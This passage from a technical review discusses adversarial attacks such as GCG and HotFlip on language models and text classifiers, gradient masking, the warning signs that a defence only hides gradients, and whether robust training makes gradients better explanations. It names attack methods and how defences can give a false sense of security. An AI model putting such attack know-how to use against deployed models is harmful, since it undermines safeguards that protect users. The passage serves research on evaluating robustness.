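Another variant, which is trained to identify hidden tokens from the gradients alone, had a perplexity of 5.79 and reduced GCG's success rate to 0.8 per cent. The drop is suspiciously large, since GCG succeeded at least 82 per cent of the time against every other variant. Gabrielli and colleagues repeated the training, got the same result and concluded that it needs deeper investigation. The training may have made this variant's gradients useless to GCG without making the model any harder to mislead.

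### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients no longer help an attacker find damaging inputs, although such inputs still exist. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues caused it deliberately with their facade. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine published defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on masking. Some used steps that have no useful derivative, and others added randomness or chained so many computations that the gradients vanished or exploded. Attacks designed around these obstacles defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

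Ross and Doshi-Velez found that a defence called distillation can make gradients small without making a network robust. Distillation divides the network's logits by a large number, here 50, during training but not in use. The logits are then 50 times larger in use, which saturates the softmax and can make the loss gradient too small for the computer to represent. On two of three datasets, a gradient-based attack therefore left the images unchanged, and the network looked robust, but images altered to fool other networks still fooled it. Networks trained with a gradient penalty resisted such images well, which suggests that their robustness was at least partly real.

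Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- An attack that takes one step succeeds more often than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to the gradients succeeds more often than one with access.
- Attacks still fail on some inputs when there is no limit on the size of the change.
- Random search finds damaging inputs where gradient-guided search finds none.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make attacks more successful.

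The absence of these signs doesn't prove that a model is robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that the list doesn't describe every case of masking.

For text, the most useful check is the control described earlier, which tries random swaps and runs the model as many times as the gradient-guided attack does. Another is to test the model on edits that damaged an ordinarily trained model. Gabrielli and colleagues report only GCG attacks on their language models, so the 0.8 per cent figure isn't yet evidence of robustness.

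The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the HotFlip comparison, where the attack also followed gradients. A classifier trained on gradient-chosen flips can lower its loss by resisting damaging flips or by making its gradients point to harmless ones. Choosing all the flips from one backward pass makes the second easier. The lower error on clean text suggests that the classifier learned something useful, but an attack with random flips would have shown how much of the fall to 69.32 per cent came from resisting damaging flips.

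### Gradients that point to relevant features

Training for robustness may also make gradients better explanations. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption that large logit gradients mark the parts of an image that matter for the task. On four image benchmarks, the assumption was often badly wrong for ordinary models but held for models trained to resist attacks. They confirmed the difference on images built so that the relevant region was known in advance. They also proved, for a simplified version of those images, that the gradients of an ordinary network with one hidden layer don't single out the relevant region.

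The gradient penalty is a plausible explanation. Under worst-case noise, every slope makes the model more vulnerable, so training should keep a slope only if it helps classification enough to outweigh the added vulnerability. Slopes along irrelevant features don't help classification, so they should shrink.

Shah and colleagues tested only images. Miyato, Zhu, Ebrahimi and their colleagues experimented on text, but they didn't check the gradients of robust and ordinary models against words known to be relevant, so their results don't show whether the finding carries over to language.

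Gabrielli and colleagues tested a related idea on product reviews. They kept a pretrained language model fixed and trained a classifier on the vector it produced for each review, with an extra term in the loss that made each class's gradient point towards other reviews in that class. This raised accuracy from 36.5 to 48.1 per cent under a gradient-guided attack, and from 36.3 to 49.3 per cent under Square, an attack that uses no gradients. Gradient masking is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement. But the attacks apparently altered the review's vector and not its words, so the experiment doesn't show that the classifier would resist a change of wording.
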